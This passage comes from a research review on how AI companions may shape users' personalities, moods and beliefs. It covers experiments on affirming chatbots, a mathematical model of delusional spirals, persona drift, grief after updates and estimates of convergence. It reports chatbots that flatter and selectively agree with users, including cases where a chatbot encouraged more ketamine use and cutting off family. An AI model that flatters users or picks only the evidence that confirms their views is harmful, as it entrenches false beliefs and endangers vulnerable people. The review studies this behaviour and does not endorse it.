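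This is the best evidence on repeated agreement, and it is fairly reassuring, but it has two important gaps. Participants chose from 16 topics, so they could bring a new dilemma to each session instead of returning to the same belief. The chatbot also had no memory of earlier conversations. A companion with memory could recall that a user suspected their sister of lying, ask about it the next day, and treat the suspicion as fact by the end of the week.

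The trial did find a change in whose advice people wanted. They usually preferred to ask friends and family rather than a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among users of the affirming chatbot than among users of the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). In another of the group's experiments, people who had just talked to an affirming chatbot felt less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26). If they then discussed it less, friends who disagreed would have fewer chances to say so.

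### Why people prefer agreement

Participants liked the chatbots that agreed with them. In live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, they rated the agreeing version's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as fair or objective. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as very biased.

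Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without saying which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. If companies train companions on what users like, or users keep the companions they enjoy, affirming ones should become more common.

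People seem to care more about whether a chatbot shares their opinions than whether it shares their personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults discuss topics such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly made the model outgoing or reserved, and for or against the proposal.

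Participants found a model more competent, trustworthy and warm when it shared their opinion. A shared personality did not have this effect. Outgoing and reserved participants liked the outgoing model about equally, but reserved participants trusted the reserved model less than outgoing participants did. Perhaps it is hard to keep a conversation going when both the participant and the model are reserved.

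People also found the model that agreed with them more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to the one that disagreed. Some of that difference could be due to unusually strong opinions returning toward the average. This effect can't explain the average shift of about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale toward the model's side, because the researchers assigned the side at random. The shift was almost identical for the outgoing and reserved models.

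Users may choose a companion because it agrees with them. If so, their views have little room to move closer to the companion's, and they are more likely to become surer of what they already believe.

### How selective agreement can mislead a rational user

In a *delusional spiral*, a false belief grows stronger over a long exchange with a chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that a perfectly logical user can fall into one, even if the chatbot never says anything false.

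Suppose a vaccine is safe, but a woman is unsure whether it is. In each round of her conversation with a chatbot, she says what she thinks, then the chatbot looks at two news stories and tells her about one of them. Each story has a 60% chance of suggesting that the vaccine is safe and a 40% chance of suggesting that it is dangerous. If the vaccine were dangerous, those chances would be reversed.

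An impartial chatbot picks one of the two stories at random, so she hears about danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot picks whichever story fits what she has just said. If she has said she is worried, it tells her a worrying story unless both stories point to safety. Both do so 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears about danger the other 64% of the time.

| Chance that the next story points to danger | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic but truthful chatbot |
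|---|---|---|
| She says the vaccine is dangerous | 40% | 64% |
| She says the vaccine is safe | 40% | 16% |

She doesn't know that the chatbot is selecting stories, so she treats each one as a random piece of news. A story pointing to danger is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (0.6/0.4), so it multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. One such story takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Each story pointing to safety divides her odds by 1.5. Once the stories pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by twelve, she is more than 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous.

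What she says depends on what she believes. If she is 50% sure of danger, she voices a worry half the time, and if she is 80% sure, she voices one 80% of the time. The chance that the next story is a worrying one is therefore

0.16 + 0.48 × (her belief that the vaccine is dangerous)

When her belief is 50%, this gives 40%, the same as with the impartial chatbot. It gives more than 50% when her belief is above about 71%. Three worrying stories in a row are enough to raise her belief past that level, and after that the conversation tends to lead her further from the truth.

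With these numbers, about 15% of the sycophantic chatbot's users would eventually become 99% sure of the false view, compared with less than 1% of those who talked to an impartial chatbot. Most of the rest would become sure of the truth, and faster than with the impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot makes an early lean in either direction hard to reverse, even though it isn't designed to mislead anyone.

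Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Making just one reply in ten sycophantic was enough to increase the share of simulated users who became certain of a false view. The share was higher still when the chatbot could also invent evidence, and it reached half when the chatbot could do this and every reply was sycophantic.

Warning users helped but did not solve the problem. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could learn to discount what it said. A chatbot that could invent evidence did less harm when it agreed nearly all the time, because they could then easily spot the pattern. Selective truths were harder to detect, so a sycophantic chatbot that selected only true facts misled warned users more than one that made things up.

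The model shows that such a spiral is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. The imaginary woman has no doctor, newspaper or sister to consult, and she never notices that she has heard much the same story before. One trusted source outside the chat would slow the spiral considerably. But real users may be worse than her at weighing evidence, so Chandra and colleagues treat their result as a best case.

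### Cases and chat logs

Chandra and colleagues describe the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks Torres, who had no history of mental illness, believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men suspected the chatbot of flattering them but carried on anyway, much like the warned users in the simulation.

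By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studies real conversations, which can show what a later interview can't, such as who first suggested an idea, whether the chatbot ever pushed back, and how the user replied. But chat logs can't show what the user would have come to believe without the chatbot. For example, early mania may lead a man to talk to a chatbot all night, and the log will make it look as if the chatbot caused the mania.

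Case reports and chat logs can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. That would require counting everyone affected and everyone who used chatbots in a similar way, but collections of these cases include only people whose conversations went wrong and who came to somebody's attention. It would also require knowing how many users would have developed delusions anyway. If one adult in 5,000 developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI, a billion chatbot users would include 200,000 such people, and many of them would tell the chatbot about their delusions. Three hundred known cases could be a small fraction of the harm that chatbots cause, or could include many people who would have become ill anyway.

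Even a very low rate could matter. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

### What carries over to companions

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, with a chatbot that participants used only once. A long relationship might make a chatbot more persuasive, because users trust it and have told it a lot about themselves. But the features tested that most resemble a relationship had little effect. Using information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, a warm style didn't change people's moral judgments, and an outgoing personality didn't make arguments more effective.

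A companion's main advantage in changing beliefs is probably the time users spend with it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain policy debates with a chatbot outside a survey, but users may well spend an evening talking to a companion about their boss. Over a year, the companion could return to the same grievance hundreds of times. No experiment has tested the effect of such repetition.

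Users seem most likely to move directly toward a companion's opinions when those opinions are stable and the user disagrees with them. Couples who start out politically divided move toward each other over years. The size of the effect of one conversation suggests that a companion could change a user's views faster, but most companions seem more likely to give in than to keep disagreeing for months.

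A companion that habitually agrees can amplify a user's beliefs even if it has no stable opinions of its own. Chandra and colleagues mention a human version of this called *co-rumination*, in which two teenage friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious and depressed. A companion can play the friend's role at any hour, without getting bored of the subject or having its own worries to talk about.

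The risk is probably greatest for beliefs about the user's own life. A user with odd ideas about vaccines will meet contrary evidence in the news or at the doctor's, but one who thinks their sister has always resented them may discuss it with nobody but the companion. The companion has only the user's account and can't ask the sister for hers. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeing replies were less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person or their point of view.

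## Companions whose personality changes or drifts

A user can become more like a companion only if the companion keeps much the same personality for months. But a companion may lose its persona, slowly adapt to its user, or change overnight when the company updates the software. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and wellbeing, calls companions a "highly stable source of interaction and validation" because they have no mood changes, conflicts or competing demands. A companion can be reliably available and supportive in this way without having a stable character.

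### Losing a persona and drifting from it

In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, an audit from July 2026, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues tested how well companions perform over long relationships. They ran 2,008 simulated conversations with 27 personas and four language models. In one test, companions answered questions about their shared history with the simulated user, and their average accuracy was only 44.4%.

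The 44.4% figure is a reason to doubt that companions offer much continuity, but it doesn't measure how often their personalities change. A companion could forget shared history, such as the name of a user's sister, and still be as dry and patient as before. It could also remember every detail and start flattering the user.

The audit's subtitle distinguishes persona collapse from behavioural drift. A companion set up as a shy, sarcastic librarian has collapsed if it suddenly starts answering like a customer-service assistant, and has drifted if its sarcasm softens a little each week until it agrees with everything. The user would probably notice a collapse at once and could paste the description back in. Drift is harder to notice, and researchers who scored the companion only at the start would be comparing its user with a personality it no longer had.

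No real users took part in the audit. Real users often repair a companion by editing its replies or reminding it who it is, so the simulations may overstate how often personas fail in practice. But the companions in Sahandi and Banks's survey had existed for 19 months on average, which leaves a lot of time for drift. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people, uses real long-term conversations. Independent raters could score the companion's side of conversations like these.

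A model playing a companion usually receives a written description of the character, followed by the conversation so far. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the hypothesis that the persona may drift because the description influences the model less as the conversation grows. In an experiment summarised in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. The experiment used an old model and no human partner, so it is weak evidence of how fast current companions drift.

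Models that forget a user's instructions tend to return to their default manner. If companions do this, one set up as a shy librarian and another as a swaggering pirate would end up sounding alike, and their users would be exposed to much the same personality whatever they had chosen. That default personality might influence users, since people's self-ratings moved slightly toward GPT-4o's after a nine-minute chat.

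A model can also drift from its default personality during long conversations, particularly those that involve vulnerable users or reflection on the conversation itself. Vulnerable users, whom researchers worry about most, may therefore have the least predictable companions.

### When the companion becomes more like the user

Users can also change a companion's personality to suit themselves. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort 22,374 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by theme. About 6% discussed how to train a chatbot to play a character. Some users described its personality in a paragraph, while others gave it sample dialogue or edited its replies to bring later ones closer to what they wanted.

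Users can shape a chatbot without meaning to. One user warned that people who reply only in single sentences should expect the bot to do the same. The changes users make don't always last. Another user, whose character was meant to be unfriendly, had to write a summary every four messages to keep it from being nice. These posts show what people chose to discuss on a forum, so the percentages aren't shares of all users.

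Many Character.AI users also play a character of their own. One lesbian user sometimes played out romances with male characters, explaining that "I'm not my character". If a user's character and the chatbot's character grow more alike, the user's personality may not have changed. Researchers would need to ask users about their lives outside the app, because what they type in character could be misleading.

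Some companions adapt without the user trying to change them. *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* (2024) describes Replika as continuously evolving to mirror the user's personality. Miru, one of the systems in *A Life of Its Own*, keeps records of its persona that include how the user responded when it contacted them. A user who ignores its jokes but answers its sympathetic messages might end up with a more earnest companion.

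A companion's opinions can shift in the same way. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. A user and companion who disagreed about immigration in January might agree by June even though the user's opinion hadn't changed.

An invented example shows how much this could mislead researchers. A user scores 2.5 on extraversion and their companion scores 4.5. Each month, the user's score moves 1% of the way toward the companion's. The table compares a companion whose score never changes with one whose score moves 10% of the way toward the user's each month.

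| | Steady companion | Adaptable companion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap left after 1 year | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| User's change after 1 year | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Gap left after 5 years | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| User's change after 5 years | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The user and the adaptable companion become much more similar, but the user changes less, because the companion soon changes to match the user. Anyone who measured only similarity would wrongly conclude that the adaptable companion had more influence on the user.

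Researchers can't calculate pull accurately if they score a changing companion only once. After a year with the adaptable companion, the user's calculated pull is 7% using the companion's first score and 22% using its last. The true rate is 1% of the remaining gap each month, or about 11% a year. To recover it, researchers would have to score the companion repeatedly.

The companion may well change more than the user, as the less powerful partner did among the dating couples and roommates. But the company that runs the software has more power over the companion than the user does.

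### Grief after an update

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined how users reacted and how much they cared about their companions in general.

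In one survey, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In another, 120 users imagined that various things had ceased to exist and rated how they would feel from 0 to 100. The mourning score is the average of their ratings for whether they would mourn and whether life would have less meaning.

| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
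|---|---|---|
| Pet | 75 | 81 |
| Replika | 64 | 75 |
| Favourite brand | 47 | 64 |

Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests that the mourning score measures something beyond annoyance at losing a useful product. However, the company's chief executive helped recruit these participants through Replika's official forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users. They were also predicting their feelings, which people often do inaccurately.

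De Freitas and colleagues studied a real loss by analysing 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Daily negative posts rose from about 23 before the Replika update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared with falls of 1 point over the same dates in 2022 and 4 points around a different Replika update. Neither the time of year nor updates in general seem to explain the reaction.

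Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked that sadness to changes in the companion.

These figures don't show how much the average user's mood changed. Forum posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, so many of the people posting after the update may not have posted before it. Upset users also had more reason to post than users who hardly noticed the update.

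De Freitas and colleagues later extended the work to ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the new analysis covered 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum. In the ChatGPT forum, it rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

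The earlier paper's daily averages imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the update, not 13%. Both analyses put the share afterward at about 38%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

Users might have been angry about losing a paid feature rather than about a change in personality, so De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion becoming cold and rejecting them had an average mourning score of 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. Having the option to restore the old companion reduced the average from 51 to 39.

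Users could mourn their companion even when an update improved it. In a similar experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It averaged 40 when the companion also became able to love more people and was in love with over 600 other users. The updates were imaginary, but the results suggest that users care about a companion's identity as well as its abilities.

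### Grief, attachment and addiction

Strong grief may not prove that users are attached or addicted to their companions. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues that looked for proof of attachment or addiction in 12 studies of chatbots and robots and found none.

The reviewers used strict definitions of attachment and behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distressed when separated from them. Grief after an update is evidence of separation distress, but a user could feel it without ever having used the companion as a secure base. Behavioural addiction requires signs such as losing control over the habit, neglecting other parts of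 life for it, or continuing despite harm, and a Reddit post expressing only sadness isn't evidence of any of these.

The review doesn't include every relevant study, and the records of the original search were lost, so the reviewers had to verify each study afterward. The reviewers found no proof of addiction in 12 studies, but that doesn't show that no one is addicted.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of companions that had been altered or lost. They found reports of separation distress, depressive symptoms and grief, but they too say the evidence doesn't establish dependency on companions as a clinical disorder. Because they included only studies of disrupted relationships, their review can't show how many users cope well with an update.

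The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But De Freitas worries that this attachment leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

For convergence, whether the bond makes users easier to influence matters more than whether it meets a clinical definition. Depressive symptoms spread between first-year roommates who felt close, so users might also take on more from a companion they love than from one they just find useful. Nobody has tested this, and grief for a companion doesn't show that the user had become more like it.

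### An update as a natural experiment

When a user chooses to switch from a warm companion to a cold one, the reason for the switch may also affect their mood or personality. A forced update removes this problem, because the company changes thousands of companions on the same day whether or not their users want it. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, because an outside event changes people's circumstances in a way that partly resembles random assignment.

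An update is also a better starting date than a person's first post in a Replika forum, which Yuan and colleagues used, because users don't choose when an update happens.

So far, researchers have mostly used updates to study grief in public posts. To study convergence, they would need questionnaires from the same people before and after an update, and independent scores for each companion both times. This is sometimes possible because companies announce a change in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Users of a companion that didn't change could serve as a comparison group.

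The direction in which users change could help to distinguish convergence from grief. Suppose an update makes every companion moderately outgoing, so that shy companions become more outgoing and boisterous ones less so. If users converge on their companions, those with formerly shy companions should gradually become more outgoing, and those with formerly boisterous ones less so. Grief should make both groups of users feel worse, probably within days, and then fade.

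Comparing heavy and light users would provide another check. A woman interviewed for Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* was working with a therapist to cut her time with her companion from 15 hours a day to eight. If influence builds up with contact, users like her should change much more than people who chat for ten minutes a day, although heavy users may also grieve more.

In March 2023, Replika partly reversed its update by letting users who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companions. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined in the first days of February, so comparing the two groups could also show how getting a companion back affects users. But the January group had known their companions for only a few days when the update came, which is too short a time for much convergence.

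When an update is forced on users, they may react to the loss of choice as well as to the companion's new personality. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts protesting against the removal of GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment to the model, but the main cause of the collective protest was that OpenAI had given users no choice. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in both ability and warmth, so any change in users after the switch might have several causes.

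Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe some users who avoid an update by exporting their old conversations and writing instructions to rebuild the companion on another platform. Lee et al. (2026) studied efforts to maintain and recover companions, using more than 41,000 posts and comments from the forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI. A study that left these users out would miss the people who cared most. A safer study would compare everyone whose companion the company changed with everyone whose companion it left alone, and would keep following those who rebuild theirs or quit.

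The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning people to a warmer or colder chatbot from the start. But its participants had no existing companion to lose, and they talked to the new one for only a month. An update affects people who chose their companions and may have talked to them for years, and no trial has yet reproduced those conditions.

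## How large a change to expect, and how fast

Nobody has tracked companion users' traits for a year, so any estimate of how much an AI companion changes people has to combine studies of human relationships with much shorter studies of chatbots.

The best evidence that traits spread comes from the Zurich study groups, but a similar experiment casts some doubt on it. In *A Replication Attempt of Personality Change Through Randomized Peer Groups*, researchers randomly assigned 351 students to groups of three to six during their first semester at university. In the planned analysis, students seemed to become more like their groupmates on all of the Big Five traits. Further checks showed that this was only regression to the mean. Unusual scores tend to move back toward the average when people are tested again, and this brought most students closer to the rest of their group.

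This problem is less likely to explain the Zurich result. Shan and Zölitz tested whether students with conscientious groupmates became more conscientious than students with careless ones. A lottery formed the groups, so students with unusual first scores were equally likely to land in either kind, and their return to normal can't explain the difference. The replication was also small, with 351 students, so its margin of error would be roughly 0.08 standard deviations, as large as the Zurich effects. Some traits probably spread a little between students, but zero is still a reasonable lower limit for the effect.

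### The cases side by side

In this table, SD means standard deviations, and "gap" means the distance between a person and whoever, or whatever, might influence them.

| Relationship | Outcome | Duration | Random assignment? | Size of effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | Big Five traits | 4 to 12 years | No | At most 2–3% of the gap a year | Not measured |
| Zurich study groups | Big Five and competitiveness | 3 months | Yes | 0.06–0.08 SD per SD of groupmates' average, for three of six traits | Competitiveness: up to 3.5 years |
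| Replication study groups | Big Five traits | One semester | Yes | None after checks | Not applicable |
| Coaching app | Trait the user chose to increase | 3 months | First month only | 0.52 SD self-rated, 0.35 SD rated by others | At least 3 months |
| Chat with GPT-4o | Self-concept | 9 minutes | Topic only | 8.5% of the gap | Not measured |
| Actor in a meeting | Mood | 30 minutes | Yes | 0.65 SD | Not measured |
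| Dating couples and roommates | Emotional reactions | 6 to 9 months | Not the couples | 14–22% of the gap | Not measured |
| Warm or cold chatbot | Emotional health | 4 weeks | Yes | 0.00 SD | Not applicable |
| Giving up AI | Loneliness | 2 weeks | Yes | 0.10 SD lower | At least 2 weeks |
| Couples | Support for political parties | 1 year | No | 0.06–0.27 points per point of partner's change | Temporary |
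| Chatbot disputing a conspiracy theory | Belief in it | One conversation | Yes | 20% of the gap | At least 2 months |
| Chatbot arguing about politics | Opinion | 9 minutes | Yes | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% left after a month |

Moods and opinions changed within half an hour, while personality traits changed less, and over months. The one exception was the coaching app, whose users had chosen what to change and practised it every day.

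People's descriptions of themselves also seem to change more easily than their behaviour. Self-ratings shifted after nine minutes with GPT-4o, and friends of the coaching app's users saw about a third less improvement than the users did. Behaviour doesn't always change later, either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations could change both attitudes and behaviour, but the two effects were uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was among the most effective ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

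The more people said they had learned, the more their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85), but learning had no clear link with behaviour (−0.16, p = 0.70). That second result implies only about eight data points, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. Even so, a companion might change what a user says about immigration without changing how they vote, or get them to attend a protest without changing their opinion.

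The evidence conflicts on how long changes in opinion last. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, while changes in political opinion shrank by more than half in one month. The effect faded even more in the experiments where AI out-argued champion debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. In a related experiment, the AI had persuaded people to donate to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

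The studies also conflict on loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group enjoyed the conversations. With so many people, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant, so the harm could be real but very small.

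This result is easier to reconcile with the others if displacement is the main cause. Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold chatbots, which took up the same amount of time, and found no difference in wellbeing. Guingrich and Graziano had their control group play word games instead of using Replika and found no significant difference in loneliness, though their trial was small. The two large experiments that changed how much people used AI, however, both found more loneliness with more use. Another possibility is amplification. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination".

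### How a companion differs from a human partner

Applying the human studies to companions requires some judgement about how the two relationships differ.

| Feature of a companion | Likely effect on its influence | Tested with chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| Always available | Stronger | Partly, by assigning people to use AI or give it up |
| Usually agrees | Stronger amplification, weaker convergence | Yes, for up to three weeks |
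| Has no needs of its own | Could go either way | Only indirectly |
| Remembers past conversations | Stronger | Yes, for up to four weeks |
| Has no body | Weaker | Partly, by comparing voice with text |
| Shares no tasks | Weaker | No |
| Has no social standing | Weaker | Partly, by telling people a human wrote the reply |

An AI companion is always available, so it has more hours in which to influence someone, and it can respond right after a quarrel, when a friend might be asleep. But the extra hours may add little, since the time couples spent together hardly affected how closely their moods were linked. No experiment has randomly assigned people to spend ten minutes or three hours a day with a companion.

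A companion that agrees with a user strengthens what the user already thinks, but it has no consistent view for the user to move toward. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on warmth, which is distinct from agreement. A deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most.

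Older studies may understate how much today's warmer models influence users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the average rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. On their scale of steering strength, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting at which people grew most attached.

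A companion has no needs of its own, so the whole conversation can be about the user. A husband who has had a bad day will sometimes change the subject, which might stop his wife from dwelling on hers. But other people's needs also change us, as when a sociable wife persuades her husband to come to a party. In the trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student, students paired with a person were the most likely to keep up the routine afterward, according to UBC, perhaps because they could give support as well as receive it. A companion can't have much long-term influence on people who stop using it.

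In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), how close people felt to a chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on how much information it had about them. The study had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. Personalisation did make some difference to how people shared information and responded to advice.

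Five days is a short time for a shared history to matter, but Kirk and colleagues found similar results in a four-week trial. Participants noticed when the chatbot had a memory, rating it 84 out of 100 for remembering them, compared with 33 when it had none. But memory moved their ratings only 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" and had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Neither trial tested whether memory helps a chatbot amplify a grievance. Akbulut and colleagues had even changed their chatbot's instructions to stop it escalating emotional conversations, as it had in a pilot study.

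A voice makes up for a little of what an AI companion lacks by having no body, but in a trial by Fang and colleagues it made no significant difference to loneliness or socialising. They didn't test whether users took on the mood the voice expressed.

The lack of shared tasks may matter more for traits. Students in Zurich were preparing for the same exam, so a groupmate's good habits had an obvious use. A companion doesn't share a task like this with the user, though it could assign tasks, as the coaching app did. It also has no reputation and can't introduce the user to friends, so its approval may count for less. This may not matter much for opinions, since agreeing replies affected people's moral judgements about as much when researchers told them that a human had written the reply.

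### A simple model of pull

Suppose that everyone uses the same companion, whose score on a trait is *C*. A user who starts at *U* closes a share *p* of the gap, so their new score is

*U* + *p*(*C* − *U*)

Take *p* = 0.05 and a companion that is 1.5 standard deviations more extraverted than the average user. Scores are in standard deviations from the original average:

| User | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
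| Reserved | −1.0 | −0.875 |
| Average | 0 | 0.075 |
| Same as the companion | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Very outgoing | 2.0 | 1.975 |

The average rises by 0.05 × 1.5, or 0.075 standard deviations. The gap between the reserved user and the very outgoing one shrinks from 3.0 to 2.85, a fall of 5%. The gap between any two users shrinks in the same proportion, so the spread of the whole group also falls by 5%.

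No single user would notice a rise of 0.075 standard deviations, which moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. People's ratings of themselves vary much more than that from one questionnaire to the next. But if the companion has 10 million users whose scores follow a bell curve, about 228,000 of them score more than two standard deviations below the average before they use it. Afterward, only about 145,000 are below that same line, a fall of more than a third. The number more than two standard deviations above the original average also falls slightly, from 228,000 to 214,000, even though the average has risen.

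Whether that is good or bad depends on the trait. Having fewer extremely anxious people would be welcome, but a population with fewer unusual people might produce fewer unusual ideas. A model used by millions could also decide a close referendum by shifting support for a proposal by one percentage point, even though hardly any voters could say that it had changed their minds.

These small shifts would largely cancel out if many influences pulled in different directions. If half of the users have a companion 1.5 standard deviations above the average and half have one equally far below it, the average stays the same. The spread still shrinks by 4.7%, because a small pull toward randomly assigned companions moves most users at the extremes toward the average. Variety preserves the spread better when people choose companions like themselves, because they then have little reason to shift. It also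 helps over the long run, because users who converge on different personas don't all end up in the same place. That protection disappears if the personas drift back to the model's default manner.

The one experiment that allows a rough check of the model doesn't fit it very well. If people closed a share of the gap, their distance from the chatbot and from one another should shrink by the same percentage. In Li and colleagues' personal group, the distance from GPT-4o fell by 8.5%, but the distance between participants by only 4.8%. A better mood could explain the difference, since it would raise everyone's self-ratings toward GPT-4o's flattering scores without making people more alike. With 46 participants, chance could explain it too.

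Another assumption of the model is that a companion's influence is equally strong in either direction. Li and colleagues suggest that people may engage less with an AI whose traits are undesirable, which would weaken its influence. A lazy companion may therefore make users lazier more slowly than an industrious one makes them more industrious.

### Ranges for a month, a year and five years

These ranges are extrapolated estimates of the average effect on someone who talks to a companion for several hours a week. The ranges for traits and mood apply when the companion stays 1.5 standard deviations above the user's starting point on the trait or mood in question, and the ranges for beliefs apply when it keeps arguing for a view the user rejects.

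| Outcome | One month | One year | Five years | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits (SD toward the companion) | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | A companion influences traits as human peers do |
| Usual mood, including loneliness (SD, positive is better) | −0.1 to +0.05 | −0.2 to +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.2 | How far the companion replaces time with people |
| Beliefs (share of the gap closed) | 7% to 20% | 3% to 30% | 0% to 30% | How quickly persuasion fades between conversations |

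**Traits.** The upper limits assume that a companion influences a user as much as a whole Zurich study group for the first three months, closing 9% of the gap between the user's traits and its own, and then as much as a spouse, closing 3% a year. The gap would shrink by 11% after a year and 21% after five, or about 0.17 and 0.32 standard deviations. Changes of about 0.06 and 0.11 standard deviations seem more likely. These assume that the companion has only the influence of one group member at first and then closes 1% of the gap a year. The change could also be zero, because three of the six traits didn't spread in the Zurich groups, spouses barely converge, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's personality changes anyone's behaviour.

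A user who wants to become more organised and has the companion coach them could change by more than this range, as the coaching app's users did. Self-ratings taken straight after a chat could also show a larger change than those in the table, but might return to normal the next day.

**Affect.** The table covers changes in how users usually feel, not the lift in mood they may well get during every conversation. The warmest chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial are unlikely to have improved emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations in a month. The upper limit for a year is the change we would see if a cheerful companion closed about 5% of the gap in the first few months, as first-year roommates may have done for depressive symptoms, and then about 1% a year, the rate at which less happy spouses improved. Over five years this adds up to about 10% of the gap, or 0.15 standard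 deviations.

The lower limits come from displacement. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks later, so a year of heavy use might do 0.2 standard deviations of harm. The five-year figure of 0.3 is mostly guesswork, and allows for friendships that lapse and are hard to restart. Someone with few friends to lose might fall near the top of the range instead.

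Users' emotional reactions could change more than their usual mood. If users converged as fast as the dating couples and roommates, they would move 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations within nine months. But those pairs met in person, and there were very few of them.

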